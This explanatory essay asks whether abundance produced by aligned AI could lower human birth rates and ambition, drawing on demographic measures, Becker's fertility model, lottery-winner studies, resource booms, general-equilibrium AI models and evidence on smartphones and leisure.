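# Could abundance from aligned AI lower human fertility and long-term ambition?

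## The worry and how it is put together

Aligned AI is artificial intelligence that reliably acts on the intentions or interests of the people it serves. Most writing about the dangers of AI concerns systems that fail to do this, but there is also a worry about what happens if they succeed. If AI produced goods and services so cheaply that most people no longer needed to work for a high standard of living, a condition called AI abundance, they might have fewer children and attempt fewer difficult things. Civilisation might then shrink or stagnate despite having the means to grow.

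The worry assumes that aligned AI makes almost everyone rich, keeps them safe, looks after them in old age, and supplies entertainment and company that suit each person closely. Children used to bring labour and support for ageing parents, and hard projects used to bring money, standing and some protection against a bad year. Abundance weakens all of those reasons, so births fall below the level that keeps a population steady. Ambition, meaning the willingness to take on long, difficult projects with a distant payoff, falls too. In this scenario nobody is harmed or deceived, and everybody gets what they asked for.

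In the middle of this argument, wealth, entertainment and security affect births and effort separately, and not necessarily in the same direction. Money makes a child easier to afford, for example, while good entertainment makes an evening with a crying baby look worse by comparison. The conclusion may still hold if one of these effects is weak, but an effect in the opposite direction may cancel out the others.

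Researchers can test each strand on existing cases. They can study lottery winners to see how unearned money affects family size. To test the effect of entertainment, they can compare districts that got television or broadband years apart, and to test the effect of security, they can study the introduction of a state pension. For effort, they can study heirs, recipients of basic income, and experiments in which some people work with an AI assistant and others without one. AI abundance would bring all these changes at once and to nearly everybody, so results from any of these cases need some adjusting before they can be applied to it.

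Births and ambition may also diverge, though two sources tie collective ambition to population size. In Chicago Booth's podcast episode *Fertility Crisis*, the historian Niall Ferguson predicts that a shrinking world will have the opposite of the dynamism that came with rapid population growth. Palladium's *The Megaproject Economy* (2025) argues that the ageing and population decline already on the way will probably rule out projects such as colonising the Solar System.

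Recent evidence suggests that a society can have fewer babies and more invention. Stone Center's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026) describes work by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and two colleagues, who found that lower birth rates have raised output per worker. According to NBER's *How Do Falling Birth Rates Affect Economic Growth?*, countries with lower birth rates also took out more patents in labour-saving technology. A birth rate one percentage point lower was associated with about 15 log points (some 16 per cent) more growth in total factor productivity, the part of output that extra labour and capital do not explain, over 30 years. It is doubtful how far this would hold under AI abundance. If firms invented because workers were scarce, AI that does the workers' jobs would remove that motive. The reverse combination is also conceivable, since people with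 more free time might raise large families and attempt little else.

### Wishes and interests

The definition of aligned AI mentions both intentions and interests, and these can differ. For example, a man of thirty might hope to have two children some day and ask an AI system every evening for something good to watch and somebody pleasant to talk to. An AI that follows his stated wishes would give him both every evening for ten years, while one that serves his considered interests, meaning what he would want after informed thought and free of manipulation, might at some point bring up his hope of having children.

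The wish-following system met its own standard. It carried out a few thousand small requests, which added up to a life he never asked for as a whole. The interest-serving system had a harder job because it had to judge what he would want on reflection, and it could get that wrong or start nagging him.

The worry is more plausible for AI that follows people's wishes, but it also applies to AI that serves their considered interests. Many people, thinking clearly, may prefer a quiet life with one child or none, and an AI that served their interests would help them live that way. The population would still shrink, though it would be much harder to call that a malfunction.

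### How demographers count

The usual measure of births is the total fertility rate, which is the number of children a woman would have if, at each age, she gave birth at the rate women of that age did in a given year. Statisticians calculate it by adding up that year's birth rates for women of each age from 15 to about 50. No woman actually experiences this set of rates, because the rates for forty-year-olds will have changed by the time today's twenty-year-olds turn forty.

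Replacement level is the fertility rate that keeps a population's size constant in the long run without migration, about 2.1 children per woman where few children die. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson, in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, that the figure is above two because about 105 boys are born for every 100 girls and some girls die before they are old enough to have children.

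At a total fertility rate of 1.4, below the replacement level of 2.1, a thousand women have 1,400 children. About 683 of them are girls, and about 667 of those girls live to become potential mothers, so the new generation is two thirds the size of the old one (1.4 ÷ 2.1). If nothing changes, those 667 women leave about 444 successors, so halving takes between one and two generations. With 30 years between mothers and daughters, the halving time is 30 × ln 2 ÷ ln(2.1 ÷ *f*), where *f* is the total fertility rate, which gives 51 years for a rate of 1.4.

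Small changes in fertility greatly change the formula's halving time in the range where many countries now are. At a fertility rate of 1.8, halving takes about 135 years. At 1.57, which Fernández-Villaverde gave as the current American rate, it takes a little over 70, and at 1.0 it takes only 28. The economists Geruso and Spears (2026) point out in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that the population shrinks indefinitely even if the birth rate stops falling, as long as it stays below two children per two adults.

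A population does not start shrinking as soon as fertility drops below replacement. Demographers call the continued growth momentum. Fernández-Villaverde illustrated it to Thompson with a couple who have one child and four living parents. The couple are not replacing themselves, yet the family has just grown from six people to seven, and it will shrink only when the grandparents die. In a country, momentum lasts 15 to 30 years. By his account, the number of children in the world has been falling since about 2012, while the total population is still rising. The 51 years in the earlier example therefore begin only once momentum runs out, and a society could be well into a long decline in births before its total population fell.

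Another weakness of the total fertility rate is that it changes with the timing of births. If every woman in a country has exactly two children, but mothers are on average a tenth of a year older each year than the year before, some births move from each calendar year into the next, and the total fertility rate is 1.8 rather than 2. Completed cohort fertility avoids this problem because it is the average number of children that women of one birth cohort have had by the end of their childbearing years. However, measuring it means waiting decades.

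Confusing the two measures has misled people before. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) counts 55 countries and territories where the annual rate had dropped below 1.5 by 2006. In 40 of them, the rate later rose by at least 0.2 from its lowest point. This looked like a recovery, but a good part of the rise came from women no longer postponing births as fast as before. Of those 40, 32 have since fallen back below 1.5. Geruso and Spears find that completed family size has not come back up where it has fallen low. Kearney and Levine (2025), in *Why Is Fertility So Low in High Income Countries?*, also favor looking at cohorts, because they think the cause lies in how successive generations rank parenthood among their priorities, not in what a child cost in a particular year.

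The cohort figure is also the better measure of AI's effect on fertility. A matchmaking system that helped couples have the same number of children three years earlier would temporarily raise the total fertility rate without changing family size.

### The world in 2026

Births were falling well before AI could have had much effect on them. In *Terra Incognita*, a paper circulated in August, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) conclude that humanity is probably now below replacement fertility for the first time in its history.

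Global fertility has probably fallen below the replacement level. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that the replacement level for the whole world is nearer 2.20 than 2.1, because more children die in poor countries, and that the actual fertility rate is roughly the same. Because the two numbers are so close, and records in parts of sub-Saharan Africa are patchy, nobody can be sure which year fertility fell below replacement. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson it was 2023, give or take a year, but his November essay, *The Luxury of Children* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026), gives 2025.

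The forecast matters more. The paper projects that world population will peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The United Nations' main projection has it reaching about 10.3 billion in the 2080s, as Aris notes, with fertility staying above replacement for another two decades. The gap comes from small differences in fertility compounding over half a century, and Fernández-Villaverde says his path matches the UN's low-fertility variant. Recent counts favour the lower path. In 37 countries with new data, parents had about 1.65 million fewer children than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent.

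For the argument about abundance, where fertility is falling matters more than the date of the peak. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent decline is mainly in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Their statistical model, fitted to data from 236 countries from 1950 onwards, splits each country's fertility into a part shared with the rest of the world and a part specific to that country. The shared part peaked in 1978. Fertility is falling today because of the separate national trends, of which 219 point downwards and none is levelling off.

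In the interview with Thompson, Fernández-Villaverde recalled that Guatemala's fertility rate fell from about 3.9 children per woman to 1.8 or 1.9 in roughly twenty years. Colombia's rate is about 1.1, far below that of the much richer United States. Within the United States, the rate for African Americans fell below that for non-Hispanic whites in 2024.

This counts against the idea that people stop having children because they have become comfortable. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* reports that advanced economies typically dropped below replacement fertility only after becoming wealthy. Countries now get there while still fairly poor. Colombia has very low fertility, so affluence cannot be a necessary condition for it. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think that very rich nations may end up with the highest fertility rates in a shrinking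 world, though still below replacement. They tentatively attribute low fertility to modernity itself, not income.

More wealth does not necessarily mean more babies, either. Singapore is one of the most prosperous places in Asia, and its fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025. Comparing Colombia with the United States also doesn't separate the effect of income from that of other differences, such as how couples divide the housework and how hard it is to get a child through school. And some of what AI abundance would bring has already reached poor countries before wealth has. A young woman in Bogotá with a smartphone can see the same entertainment and the same pictures of other ways to live as someone in California. If those are what lowers births, AI abundance could still reduce fertility, but wealth would not be the reason.

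### Hopes and fears about AI

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick remark that AI could change their whole outlook, without saying in which direction. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called falling birth rates a "real problem" on a podcast in 2025 and encouraged people to have children. The Mainstream's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says Future AI Could Make Raising Children Easier* quotes him as saying that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) will give people "more abundance, more time, more resources", and that he hopes they will turn back to family and community. This assumes that a lack of time and money keeps people from having children.

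Daniel Hess, a writer who campaigns for higher birth rates, thinks AI is more likely to lower births than to raise them. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, he says that robots might one day take over some childcare and that AI might improve matchmaking, but he expects no help with nappies or night feeds in the near future. He also describes three ways AI could lower births. It could cut the earnings and status of young graduates. It could hit men's jobs harder than women's, and studies tend to link higher male income with more children. AI companions could also draw people away from dating altogether.

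Two of Hess's three mechanisms, lost wages and lost status, involve people losing out, rather than AI making almost everyone rich. If the gains are shared widely, the lost wages stop mattering. Status may be harder to share, because a young man with a generous income but no job that anyone needs him to do might still find it hard to attract a partner. Abundance leaves only the third mechanism, AI companions, fully intact, since they would keep getting better and cheaper. The economics writer Noah Smith is also alarmed about low fertility, though in Noahpinion's *Let's save the human species* he argues against people who expect robots to make the shortage of workers harmless.

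Altman and Hess could both be right about the mechanisms they describe. If an AI does the chores, a couple can spend the free evening on a child or on something the AI has made for them.

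## Income, wealth and the number of children

Fertility has historically fallen as countries have grown richer, which casts some doubt on Altman's hope that abundance will bring people back to family life. *The economics of fertility*, by Doepke, Hannusch and colleagues, tracks the total fertility rate since 1850 in eleven countries that are now rich, including Britain, Japan and the United States. The rate was between four and five for most of the nineteenth century, began to fall quickly around 1900, and had settled between 1.4 and 2.1 by the late twentieth century. Comparisons between countries at a single date used to show the same pattern. In 1970, fertility was above five in almost all countries with an income per head below $1,000 (in 2010 prices) and below three in most of those above $20,000.

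Economists call a good normal if people buy more of it as they get richer, and inferior if they buy less, as with long coach journeys once people can afford to fly. Gary Becker, who began the economic study of fertility, argued in 1960 that children are normal goods. This is plausible because few parents who come into money wish they had fewer children. If Becker was right, something else that came with economic growth must have pushed births down, and AI abundance might not bring it.

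### Becker's model

Suppose a couple have *T* hours over their adult lives to divide between paid work and looking after children. They earn a wage *w* for each hour of work, and they also have unearned income *V*, meaning income that does not depend on working, such as a dividend or a lottery prize. Each child costs *p* in money and *t* in hours. With *n* children they work *T* − *tn* hours, so what they can spend on everything else, *c*, is

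*c* = *w*(*T* − *tn*) + *V* − *pn*

Moving the terms with *n* to the left gives

*c* + (*p* + *wt*)*n* = *wT* + *V*

The right-hand side is the couple's full income, which is what they would have if they worked every available hour. The bracket on the left is the full price of a child. It consists of the money cost *p* and the time cost *wt*, measured here as the pay the parents give up.

The simplest assumption about what people want is that the couple maximise (1 − *s*) ln *c* + *s* ln *n*, where *s* is the weight they put on children. With logarithms, they always spend the share *s* of their full income on children, whatever a child costs. Dividing that spending by the price gives the number of children:

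*n* = *s*(*wT* + *V*) / (*p* + *wt*)

In this example, two adults each have 2,000 hours a year for 40 years, so *T* is 160,000 hours. Each child requires $100,000 and 15,000 hours, and *s* is a quarter.

| Case | Wage | Unearned income | Full income | Price of a child | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 | none | $3.2m | $400,000 | 2.0 |
| Some unearned income | $20 | $0.8m | $4.0m | $400,000 | 2.5 |
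| Double wage | $40 | none | $6.4m | $700,000 | 2.3 |
| More unearned income | $20 | $1.6m | $4.8m | $400,000 | 3.0 |
| More unearned income, double wage | $40 | $1.6m | $8.0m | $700,000 | 2.9 |
| Low wage, mostly unearned income | $5 | $2.4m | $3.2m | $175,000 | 4.6 |

Unearned income always raises the number of children, because it gives the couple more to spend without changing the price of a child. A higher wage also makes the couple richer, but it makes every hour with a child more expensive. It raises births if *pT* is greater than *tV* and lowers them if *pT* is smaller. With the numbers above, the effect reverses at an unearned income of about $1.07 million, which is why doubling the wage raises the number of children in the third row and lowers it in the fifth.

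This simple version does not explain the historical fall in fertility. Most families in 1900 had almost no unearned income, so *tV* was close to zero and rising wages should have led them to have slightly more children. If raising children took only time and no money, the wage would cancel out and these families would have *sT*/*t* children however much their wages rose.

### Why births fell as wages rose

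One way to get the fall is to assume that people readily substitute other things for children. With logarithmic utility, a 1 per cent rise in the price of a child relative to other goods reduces the ratio of children to other goods by 1 per cent. Suppose it reduces the ratio by 2 per cent instead, and consider a couple who spend a quarter of their full income on two children, each of whom takes 20,000 hours of their time and no money. When the wage doubles, their spending on children falls from a third of their other spending to a sixth. They now spend one seventh of their full income on children and have 1.1 of them. They could still afford two, but travel, clothes and restaurants have become much cheaper relative to an hour at home, and this version assumes that people are fairly willing to have more of those things and fewer children.

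Another way is to let parents choose how much to spend on each child. Economists call this the trade-off between quantity and quality. Suppose parents care about the number of children and also, with a relative weight θ, about each child's prospects, which depend on a basic amount *e*₀ that comes free plus whatever the parents spend, *e*. They maximise (1 − *s*) ln *c* + *s*[ln *n* + θ ln(*e*₀ + *e*)], and where children cost only time and this spending, the best choice is

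*e* = (θ*wt* − *e*₀) / (1 − θ)

as long as that is above zero. Let a child take 10,000 hours, let θ be a half and let *e*₀ be worth $50,000. At a wage of $10 the couple spend nothing extra and have four children. At $20 they spend $100,000 on each child and have 2.7, and at $40 they spend $300,000 on each and have 2.3. The wage raises the cost of having another child, so spending more on the children they already have becomes the better buy. But that spending then makes a further child more expensive still, because the new child will need it too.

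According to Doepke and colleagues, both explanations fit the older data well but fit recent data from rich countries badly. Children there no longer work, nearly all of them stay in school until adulthood, and someone other than the mother often looks after them, so mothers' wages and decisions about schooling no longer affect family size as they once did. Within many countries, income and births are now roughly unrelated, and among high-income countries, the richer ones tend to have higher birth rates. It would therefore be a mistake to assume from the older pattern that abundance will lower birth rates further.

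### If the money stops coming from wages

Past growth reached most families as higher pay, which raised the price of parents' time along with their income. If AI does most of the work, abundance might instead reach them through dividends, public payments or very low prices, while their wages are low. In Becker's terms, *V* would be high and *w* low. The couple in the last row of the table have the same full income as the couple in the first row, but three quarters of it is unearned and their wage is $5. A child costs them less than half as much, and they have 4.6 children instead of two.

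The 4.6 should not be read as a forecast, because the model assumes that the couple spend their time only on work and childcare. It leaves out leisure, which people can enjoy even when nobody would pay for their time. The more important result is that births rise in this model under the combination that AI might bring. They also rise in the easy-swapping and spending-per-child versions, because in both it was a rising wage that brought births down.

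Evidence on falling wages is harder to interpret, because wages seldom fall without something else going wrong. *Fortunate Families?* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues) reviews 20 studies that used events such as job losses to trace the effect of income on families. Most found that births rise and fall with men's income. Many found the opposite for women, as a model that counts the wages lost to childcare predicts if mothers do most of it. However, *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility* (Tsai, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Kristiina Huttunen and Jenni Kellokumpu that births fell more after a woman lost her job than after a man did, although the family lost less income. Being out of work frees up hours, but it also makes the future uncertain. AI abundance would have to come with a dependable income before lower wages for the time given up to childcare could raise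 births as the model predicts.

### What lottery winners did

A lottery prize is close to a pure increase in *V*, because it does not change the winner's hourly pay or the hours a child takes.

Cesarini and his colleagues published the journal version of their Swedish lottery study in 2026. People who buy more tickets win more, so the researchers sorted players into groups in which only chance determined prize size. For example, one group was everyone who won a single lump sum on a particular scratch card in the same year under the same prize list. They used population registers to count the children that players conceived after the draw. The sample has 88,124 observations of people aged 18 to 44. About 90 per cent are of people who won nothing or less than 10,000 kronor, but the estimates depend largely on the big prizes.

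A million kronor, about $140,000, is between five and six years' disposable income for the median Swedish adult. Ten years after winning that much, men had 0.056 more children than they would otherwise have had, an increase of 14 per cent. Women had 0.008 more, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. For both sexes together, the increase was 0.033 children, or 8 per cent. The difference between men and women could be due to chance.

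Marriage accounts for part of the men's response. Winning a million kronor raised an unmarried man's chance of marrying within five years by 4.7 percentage points, from a base of 16 per cent, and the effect seems to come mainly from men with below-median incomes. Cesarini and colleagues roughly estimate that more marriage and less divorce account for 20 to 40 per cent of the additional children. Age may explain why women responded less, since the gap between the sexes is widest among winners over 35, when many women can no longer have children.

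In Taiwan, Tsai and colleagues studied 406,922 lottery winners aged 20 to 44. They could not see how many tickets each person bought, so they compared winners with people who would win similar amounts six years later. Those who won more than NT$1 million (4.7 million on average) had 0.317 more children over the next six years. The later winners had 0.254 more over a matching period before they had won anything, a difference of 0.063. The full method also uses the size of each prize, to remove any difference in trend between people who tend to win large sums and those who tend to win small ones. It gives the same result, 0.063 more children for every NT$5 million (about US$165,000), or roughly 20 per cent. When the researchers randomly shuffled the prizes among winners a thousand times, they almost never got an effect that large.

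Most of these were first children. Winners who were already parents had fewer additional births and spent more on the children they had. They were more likely to buy homes in neighbourhoods that send many students to leading universities, and more likely to send a child to study abroad. This is hard to reconcile with the version of the model in which parents choose how much to spend on each child. In that version, spending per child depends on the wage and not on unearned income, so a windfall pays for more children and more of other things but does not raise spending per child. Taiwanese parents put some of their winnings into schooling, and people living on AI dividends might do the same.

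The effect was also largest among winners with no bank deposits, who had 0.085 more children for every NT$5 million they won. Winners with savings showed no clear response. Larger prizes had less effect per dollar. People who won more than NT$50 million (about US$1.7 million) had 0.275 more children within six years, so at least ten times the money produced about four times the effect.

Lottery winnings appear to have less effect on fertility in the United States. Cesarini and his colleagues put the three modern studies on one scale. Five years after a win, $100,000 had produced 2.1 additional children per hundred winners in Sweden, 1.4 in Taiwan and 0.1 in the United States, where the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. The average, weighted by precision, is just under one. This may be a little low, because the Taiwanese figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, in which Tsai,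 Han and colleagues (2022) estimated 0.05 children per NT$10 million. The current estimate per dollar is about two and a half times as large, probably in part because the earlier version included prizes of up to NT$100 million and the current one stops at NT$50 million.

An older lottery had a larger effect. In 1832 the state of Georgia gave away land by lottery, and winners received plots worth about five years of an unskilled labourer's pay. Winners had 0.18 more children on average than losers over the next 18 years. However, children could work on nineteenth-century farms, so more land also made them more useful.

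These findings support Becker's claim that children are a normal good, meaning that people want more of them as their income rises, and make it hard to argue that money itself discourages people from having them. But the effects are small. The United States, with a fertility rate of 1.57, is about half a child per woman short of replacement, and jackpots in Taiwan raised the number of children winners had by only about half that much. This effect covers only six years, and people who had been rich since the age of twenty might respond more. Winners in their twenties had 0.1 more children for every NT$5 million, twice the increase among older winners.

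### Booms and dividends

A resource boom enriches a whole district, unlike a lottery, which enriches scattered individuals. Dan Black and three colleagues found that births rose with men's earnings in the Appalachian coalfields when energy prices jumped in the 1970s. Melissa Kearney and Riley Wilson found the same in places where fracking for oil and gas took off in the 2000s. Births there rose among both married and unmarried parents, although marriage did not become more common. Doepke and colleagues cite both papers, among other studies, as evidence that births usually rise when men's incomes go up for reasons outside the family.

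The booms raised wages, but mostly men's, and mothers did most of the childcare. For such a couple, a rise in the husband's pay works much like unearned income, because it doesn't increase the wages the mother gives up to care for children. The booms are therefore decent evidence about *V* but poor evidence about the effect of changing both parents' wages. They do show that births can rise when many neighbours get richer together.

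Alaska comes closest to a universal payment. Since 1982 the state has paid every resident an equal yearly dividend from its oil fund, usually between one and two thousand dollars. Nishant Yonzan and two colleagues found that the dividend raised births. But parents also collect it for each child, so having a baby increases the family's income. In Becker's formula, the dividend both raises *V* and lowers *p*, so we can't tell which change caused the rise in births. By the same logic, a payout from AI profits would encourage births more if it went to children as well as adults than if it went only to adults.

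Rising house prices make homeowners wealthier but also raise the price of the larger home that a second child would need, so they can either increase or reduce births. Tsai and colleagues cite studies in which a $12,000 rise in the value of a family's home raised the fertility rate by 2.1 per cent in the United States and 2.4 per cent in Denmark. A study of China, however, found that rising home values reduced births.

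### AI in a model economy

In Becker's model, the wage and unearned income are given. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) puts a similar household into an economy where wages, profits and interest rates adjust to one another. Firms produce with labour, ordinary capital and AI capital. Each child takes about a fifth of a young household's time and costs no money, and preferences are logarithmic.

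In Yango's model, a small, temporary improvement in AI raises output by about 0.11 per cent and wages by 0.027 per cent, and births go up only marginally. Wages rise because Yango assumes that AI replaces labour only moderately easily, with an elasticity of substitution (how readily firms swap one for the other) of 2. Above about 3.03, AI would push wages down. Yango considers an elasticity that high implausible, since most estimates for labour and ordinary capital are below 1. But those estimates are based on machines that could do only part of what a worker does, so they are a weak guide to AI that could do nearly all of it.

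Yango attributes the additional births to the higher wage, which makes households richer. The formula in the paper's appendix, which is Becker's with *p* set to zero, suggests a different cause. It makes births proportional to 1 + *d*/*w*, where *d* is the dividends that young households receive from firms and *w* is the wage. A higher wage alone therefore lowers births, and births rise only if dividends grow faster than wages. If dividends start at a tenth of wages, births do not change when both double, but they rise by 27 per cent when dividends double and wages halve.

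Yango seems to be mistaken in warning that births would fall if AI were a close enough substitute for workers to cut wages. Output still grows in that case, and dividends are a fixed share of output, so dividends rise relative to wages and births should rise too. So Yango's model agrees with Becker's that low wages combined with high unearned income favour births.

How much AI raises births depends on who receives the gains. In Yango's model, the return on AI capital goes to savers after they retire, too late to affect how many children they have. Young households get only their wages and the firms' dividends. A real society could pay AI income to people in their twenties, which would presumably have a larger effect on births. However, people who expect to live longer save more for retirement and have fewer children. In the model, a small rise in survival lowers births by about 0.2 per cent,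 far more than an equally large improvement in AI raises them. If AI also lengthened lives, it could lower births on balance.

### When everybody wins

The lottery studies don't show what happens when a whole society grows rich. A prize might lead a Swedish man with a low income to marry because it makes him financially secure, in which case making all such men secure should produce more marriages. It might instead help him marry by making him better off than the other men his partner might have chosen, an advantage he wouldn't gain if everyone's income rose. Cesarini and colleagues could not tell these two explanations apart. If men's rank is what matters, they think their estimates are probably an upper limit on the effect of a general rise in wealth. In the working-paper version, Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2023) warn that applying the results to a setting where everyone gets a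 windfall may be misleading.

The warning applies most clearly to births that come about through marriage, which account for between a fifth and two fifths of the effect among Swedish men and 29 per cent of the effect in Taiwan. Without those births, more than half of the effect would remain. But rank may matter for the remaining births too. A lottery winner lives among people who have not won, whose ideas about how many children to have and what each child needs stay the same. If everyone became rich, those ideas could change, and the winners' behaviour does not show in which direction.

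Some things parents buy would also stay scarce. The Taiwanese winners could move near better schools because few others had won. If every family had the same money, they would bid up the price of the same homes. AI that made food, clothing and tutoring almost free would not create more places at the top universities. The money cost of a child would then rise with income. In the last row of the table, increasing that cost from $100,000 to $325,000 brings the couple back from 4.6 children to two.

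## Entertainment, phones and AI companions

The couple in Becker's model had only two uses for their time, paid work and children. If AI took over most paid work, leisure would fill many of the freed hours, and better leisure could lower births. The more parents enjoy their free time, the more they give up when they spend it on a child, even if they have no job. Better leisure can also keep people at home who would otherwise have gone out and met a partner.

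### What a free evening is worth

Take the couple from the earlier table, with 160,000 hours to divide over their adult lives and 15,000 hours of care for each child. Suppose that neither has a job and that money is no constraint, so they choose only between children and leisure. If they maximise *s* ln *n* + λ ln(*T* − *tn*), where λ is the weight they put on leisure, the best number of children is

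*n* = *sT* / [(*s* + λ)*t*]

The formula contains no wage, but each child still takes 15,000 hours of leisure. With λ at 4⅓ times *s*, the couple have two children. If better games, films and company raise λ by half, they have 1.4. If machines also did a third of the childcare, the couple would be back at 2.1. Under this formula, Altman's hope would come true only if AI got better at childcare about as fast as it got better at entertaining parents. The formula overstates the conflict between childcare and leisure because it treats them as entirely separate, when families can enjoy some leisure, such as films, together.

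*Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men* (Aguiar et al., 2021) uses the same approach to study work, treating better computer games as an increase in the value of an hour of free time. *A Quantitative Model of Non-Marriage and Fertility* (Yanagimoto, 2026) applies it to marriage and births in Japan. In Japanese survey data, mothers had about 34 fewer hours of leisure a week one year after their first child's birth, and fathers had about 7 fewer. Leisure here means what remains of a 112-hour waking week after paid work, commuting, housework and childcare. Nearly a quarter of single people aged 25 to 34 gave their hobbies as a reason for not marrying.

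In Yanagimoto's model, single people meet at random, marry if both expect to gain, and then bargain over housework and free time. Yanagimoto fitted the model to 2019–2023 and then reset three things to their 2005–2009 values: women's pay relative to men's, the way couples divide housework, and the value of leisure. Together, changes in these three account for 73 per cent of the fall in completed family size. The change in the value of leisure accounts for 28 per cent on its own, and the change in who does the housework accounts for about 50. The paper's summary mentions only entertainment as a cause, so readers could easily mistake the 73 per cent for the effect of entertainment alone.

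Even the 28 per cent is shaky. Yanagimoto inferred how good entertainment was in each period from the free time of single men, who were working less by the end, rather than measuring it directly. Anything else that shortened their working week, such as the legal cap on overtime that Japan began to introduce in 2019, is therefore counted as better entertainment.

### Fewer chances to meet

The demographer Lyman Stone, in *The (Fake) Long Decline of Fertility*, puts more weight on people failing to pair up. He attributes about half of the decline in births since 2007 to fewer people having a partner, a fifth to less sex among people in a given situation, and a quarter to more effective contraception, though he gives no source for these shares. He argues that being alone used to be dull but no longer is, because of streaming, games and pornography. As more people stay in, those who would still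 like to go out find fewer others to go out with.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *The Collapse of Teen Fertility in the Digital Era*, build a model around that last point. A teenager with a free afternoon can meet friends or go on the phone. If a share *m* of the friends are on their phones, meeting in person is worth α(1 − *m*) + θ, where θ is this teenager's own taste for company. The phone is worth β + δ*m* − *p*, where *p* is its price, adjusted for quality. Both options are worth more when friends choose them too. The teenager picks the phone if

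θ ≤ β − *p* − α + (δ + α)*m*

When friends' choices matter a lot compared with differences in taste, a gradual fall in the price can produce a sudden change in behaviour. With the values in the paper's diagram and tastes centred on zero, the share on phones rises gradually to about 11 per cent as *p* falls to 1.46. If the price drops any further, almost everybody switches to phones, because each teenager who leaves makes going out less worthwhile for the rest. The price would then have to rise above 2.54 to bring them back.

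The main evidence for such a tipping point is that the trend in teenage births shifted downwards in many countries at once. In 19 high-income countries, the typical growth rate of the teenage birth rate dropped sharply from 2008. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo lined up 128 countries by the date when smartphones arrived in each. They defined that date as the iPhone's launch in the country or the year when mobile subscriptions passed 80 per 100 people, whichever was later. The same downward shift appears across all 128. After they subtracted the trend in each country's overall birth rate, births to women over 25 showed no such shift.

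Teenagers' use of time fits the model too. The time American teenagers spent socializing in person fell from 68 minutes a day in 2003 to 38 in 2019, while their computer leisure rose from 22 minutes to 96. In England and Wales, where contraception is free, conceptions among under-18s fell by 1.3 per cent a year before 2007 and by 8.9 per cent a year afterwards.

Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *Wide and Shallow*, extend the idea to adults. They assume that close relationships depend on a stock of "depth", *D*, which people build only by spending time together and which wears away otherwise:

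*D* today = (1 − δ) × *D* last year + time invested this year

Here δ is the rate at which depth wears away. The yearly chance of a birth is 1 − *e*^(−*D*/κ), where κ is a constant. This curve is flat at the top, so the effect of losing half their depth depends on how much a couple had to begin with. The chance drops from 98 to 86 per cent if *D*/κ falls from 4 to 2, but from 86 to 63 per cent if *D*/κ falls from 2 to 1. Cheaper and better phones make each minute of other leisure more enjoyable, so people put less time into depth and more into many slight acquaintances. When Hudson and Moscoso Boedo hold the price of phones at its 2007 level in the model, 43 per cent of the American decline disappears.

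That 43 per cent depends on the assumption that phones weaken relationships, because the model has no other way for cheaper phones to affect births. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo also look for more direct evidence by using the higher expense of building networks on hilly ground. They estimate that 10 percentage points more 4G coverage made a county's teenage birth rate fall by a further 9.8 percentage points between 2003 and 2018. If that held at every level of coverage, the rate would fall by 98 percentage points more in a county with full coverage than in one with none. The American teenage birth rate fell by only about 70 per cent between 2007 and 2024, so part of the estimate probably reflects other differences between hilly and flat counties.

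Their figures on marriage are more persuasive as description. Between 2003 and 2024, the married share of Americans aged 25 to 44 fell from 64 to 54 per cent, and the average number of children at home among the married fell from 1.66 to 1.55. They attribute 70 per cent of the decline in children per adult to the smaller married share. In Finland, by contrast, a study they cite found that about three quarters of the fall in first births since 2010 came from couples who were already together. Fewer people meeting partners cannot explain much of that fall, but the rising value of free time might.

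Better matchmaking may not help as much as expected, either. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo cite work by Büyükeren and colleagues, who found that as the dating app Tinder spread through American colleges, students had more casual sex but were no more likely to form lasting relationships.

### The iPhone and AT&T

*Is the iPhone Birth Control?* (Myers and Hooper, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to isolate the effect of smartphones on births. From 29 June 2007 to 10 February 2011, Americans could buy an iPhone only with a contract from the phone company AT&T, whose mobile broadband did not reach everywhere. The paper therefore compares 914 counties where the network covered more than 90 per cent of people with 1,399 where it covered less than 10 per cent, leaving out the 794 in between. Because most babies born in 2007 were conceived before the launch, it counts 2008 as the first year in which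 the phone could have affected births.

Teenage births fell by 26 per cent between 2007 and 2011 in the covered counties and by 14 per cent in the others. But the covered counties were far more urban, so Myers and Hooper adjust the comparison in two ways. The first method gives extra weight to uncovered counties that resemble the covered ones in Republican vote and in the urban, Black and Hispanic shares of their population, then controls for local unemployment, poverty, incomes and house prices. The second weights the uncovered counties so that their births followed the same trend before 2008 as births in the covered ones.

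| Mother's age | Change in births, matching on population | Change in births, matching on earlier trend | Same test on Verizon, 2008–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | −4.5% | −8.0% | no effect |
| 20–24 | −3.2% | −6.6% | no effect |
| 25–29 | −1.0% (could be chance) | −1.3% | births fell |
| 30–34 | −2.7% | −3.6% | births fell |
| 35–39 | −1.4% (could be chance) | −1.3% | births fell |
| 40–44 | −6.4% (could be chance) | −2.5% | unclear |

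The last column is a placebo test, which repeats the analysis where no effect should appear. Verizon, a rival company, had mobile broadband but no iPhones or Android phones until November 2009. If births fell in counties that had only Verizon, something other than smartphones must have caused the decline.

Myers and Hooper calculate that the iPhone accounts for 33 to 52 per cent of the fall in the general fertility rate (births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44) between 2007 and 2011. The rate fell by 6.2 births per 1,000 women, or about 9 per cent, and they attribute between 2.1 and 3.2 of that drop to the phone. This large share of the fall is therefore consistent with the phone lowering the rate itself by only a few per cent. The estimate does not cover the years since 2011, when well over half of the decline to 2024 took place.

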